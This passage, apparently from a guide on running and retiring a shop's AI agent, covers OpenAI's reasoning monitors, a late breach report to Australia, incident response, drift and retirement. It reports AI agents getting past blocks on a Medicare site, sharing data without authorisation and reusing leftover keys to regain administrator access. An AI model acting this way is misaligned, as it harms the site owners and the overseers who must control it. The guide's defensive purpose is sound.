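OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff could let a test continue without showing that it was safe. OpenAI is also building tools that can halt all tests of a given type, and is working on automatic shutdown in case nobody responds.

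The evidence about the agents is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI's response. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. METR accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits but no payment, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned fixes, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

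### The late warning to Australia

OpenAI was much slower to report another intrusion. On 18 June, during an internal test, an agent researching medical spending got past blocks on an Australian website for Medicare statistics. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government documents to show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after finding it. It sent the warning to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They opened it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

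OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for publication. Delaying publication can give a victim time to fix a weakness, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

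Hugging Face had already found its intruder when OpenAI contacted it, but Australia's government learned of the Medicare access from OpenAI. The shop could be in OpenAI's position or Hugging Face's, so it should keep a telephone contact at each supplier and have someone monitor the address where it receives security reports.

### Responding in order

Suppose the shop discovers one morning that a new model version has been marking delivery questions as damage claims. Its response could go as follows:

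1. Stop. A clerk presses the stop button, and staff take over the inbox.
2. Revoke credentials. Someone cancels all the agent's passwords and keys, then looks for any accounts or keys the agent created.
3. Preserve evidence. Before anyone repairs the system, they copy the logs, memory, settings and version numbers. Even a necessary repair can erase evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, this also cleared the live message board, although OpenAI had saved the old storage.
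4. Undo effects. Staff cancel refunds still on hold and list everything else the agent did since the update.
5. Notify. The shop tells affected people what it knows and sends details later. Under the GDPR, it must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
6. Find the cause. An investigator compares the last correct case with the first wrong one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The shop could at least choose someone who didn't build the agent.
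7. Retest. The agent must pass tests based on the failure and several variations of it before it restarts.

Staff shouldn't wait until step five to give urgent warnings. If the agent has told a customer to keep a heater that smells of burning, someone should phone the customer while a colleague stops the agent.

### What the shop can undo

| Agent's action | Can the shop undo it? | What else it should do |
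|---|---|---|
| Refund still in its one-hour hold | Yes, by cancelling it | Correct any message that promised the money |
| Refund already sent | Only if the recipient returns the money | Correct the refund total for that order |
| Refusal of a valid claim | Mostly, by paying it late | Apologise and look for similar refusals |
| False note saved in memory | Yes, by deleting it | Review every later decision that used the note |
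| Address sent to a stranger | No | Warn the customer and ask the stranger to delete it |
| Advice to keep a dangerous heater | No | Phone the customer |

For payments, the loss is at most the daily cap multiplied by the number of calendar days, including part-days, before the agent stops. Suppose a clerk checks refunds at 8 a.m. each day, and the daily cap resets at midnight. A fraudster who took over payments just after one check could take $25,000 by midnight and, under the hourly cap, another $20,000 before the next check. If the clerk checked every four hours, a takeover could span at most five clock hours, which would limit the loss to $12,500.

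Faster detection and lower caps both reduce this maximum. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare access within 55 days. If the shop took 55 days to notice, the maximum would be about $1.4 million.

### Drift

An agent can get worse after release even if nobody at the shop changes it. Engineers call this drift. The supplier may change the model, a tool may return different data, or customers may start complaining about a new product. The shop can detect some unannounced changes by running the agent on the same private set of emails every week and comparing the results with those from launch.

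It can also watch live decisions. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 emails a day and marks an average of 100 as damage claims. If the emails were independent of each other, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A count of 130 would be more than three standard deviations above average and worth investigating. Real counts vary more, for example after a holiday, so the shop should base the threshold on its own records.

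Such an alert can miss a slow change if the shop compares each week only with the one before. If the daily average rose by two claims every week, it would double in a year without any sudden jump. If the shop instead compared each week with the launch average of 100, it would see a 30% rise, to 130, after 15 weeks.

Counting incidents can also hide a change in how serious they are. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply.

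The test plan already specifies what to retest after each kind of change. The shop also has to decide when the head of operations must approve the agent again:

- A tighter limit needs no new approval. The shop can apply it immediately, then check that genuine claims still go through.
- A new model version, revised instructions or a changed tool needs approval after testing, because the existing safety case assumes the old configuration.
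- A new refund policy needs approval too. Someone should also look for saved notes that reflect the old policy.
- A new permission, a higher cap or a new kind of input needs a revised failure table as well as approval, and the agent should return to drafts until it has a record with the change.

If the supplier changes the model without notice, the approval lapses until the agent passes the tests again.

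### Retiring the agent

Hardly any published evidence shows how well organisations retire agents. The lifecycle that Syed and colleagues propose ends with monitoring. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model is a useful example, but it was an emergency shutdown of a model that had never been on sale.

OpenAI did not find everything at once, even with the whole company mobilised. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but they found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Leftover credentials can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running a different model had used key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

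The shop should begin retirement by naming a new owner for every open case, including those of customers waiting for a return label or a promised call. It can then stop new emails from reaching the agent, complete or cancel held refunds, and revoke the agent's identities at the payment company, mail service and database. Staff also need to find scheduled tasks that run without the model. For example, if the scaffold retries failed payments every night, it could pay a refund a week after the agent is retired.

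The shop should decide separately what to do with the agent's memory and its logs. Once staff have copied any promises into the open cases, the shop can delete most customer notes, along with their summaries, embeddings and backups. It may need to keep payment records for tax and some logs for disputes, so each file it keeps needs an owner and a deletion date. The shop should also ask its suppliers what data they still hold.

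Test copies, old backups and staff laptops may still contain the agent or its keys. To check, someone should try a one-cent refund with each old credential and send a claim to the agent's old address. Every refund should fail, and a clerk should receive the claim. The shop should keep alerts on the old identities for several months, because any attempt to use one would mean that a copy is still running or someone has found a key.
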